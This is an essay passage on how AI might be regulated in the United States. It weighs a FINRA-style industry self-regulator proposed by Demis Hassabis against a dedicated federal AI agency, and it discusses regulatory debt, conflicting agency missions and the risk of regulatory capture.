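In the summer of 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI version of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees American securities brokers. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised the idea. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

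Ramzanali and Lenhart object that FINRA works only because it enforces laws passed by Congress and is supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. They cite Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation. The group doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with that support. Tom Wheeler, a former FCC chairman, also argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026) that self-regulation is not enough.

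An industry body could hire experts and update tests faster than most governments, so it might be well suited to developing measurements. It is less suited to deciding penalties. FINRA oversees thousands of brokerage firms, but an AI body would have a few powerful members judging their direct rivals. They might go easy on one another or write rules that keep out new competitors.

Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency instead. It would require safety testing and transparency, promote competition, protect personal data and prepare for later technologies. They say the government has built up "regulatory debt" by relying on laws written for other industries and purposes, much as programmers who take shortcuts to meet a deadline make each later change harder. One of their examples is the Commerce Department's use of export controls to withdraw Anthropic's models. Officials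 lifted that restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations.

A law written for AI could give companies the published standard that export controls lacked. But the proposed agency would have several missions, and Carrigan found that agencies with more programs tend to perform worse. The missions could also conflict, since expensive safety tests could reduce competition by favoring large companies, which can more easily afford them. The new agency would also be exposed to political pressure. Trump has dismissed members of both the FTC and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so the new agency's leaders might doubt that they could punish a favored company and keep their jobs.

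An agency devoted only to AI safety would avoid some of these conflicts, but critics could object that it would be too strict, because the public would blame it for accidents and give it little credit for the useful products it allowed. Critics of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission make the same argument about reactors. Legislators could reduce this risk by setting deadlines for decisions and letting companies appeal, although drug approval shows that deadlines can rush officials.

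The opposite objection is that a regulator with only one industry to oversee is easier to capture. Thrifts owned the regional Home Loan Banks, whose heads supervised the thrifts in their regions. Hundtofte found that forbearance tended to be lower in states where some thrifts were supervised by the FDIC, which also supervised commercial banks. The FDIC also had more than 3,500 employees and nearly twice as much money as the thrift fund, so its wider responsibilities may not explain the difference. An agency that lacks the money to act on a violation has a reason not to find it, which suggests that a new AI regulator's funding matters as much as its independence.
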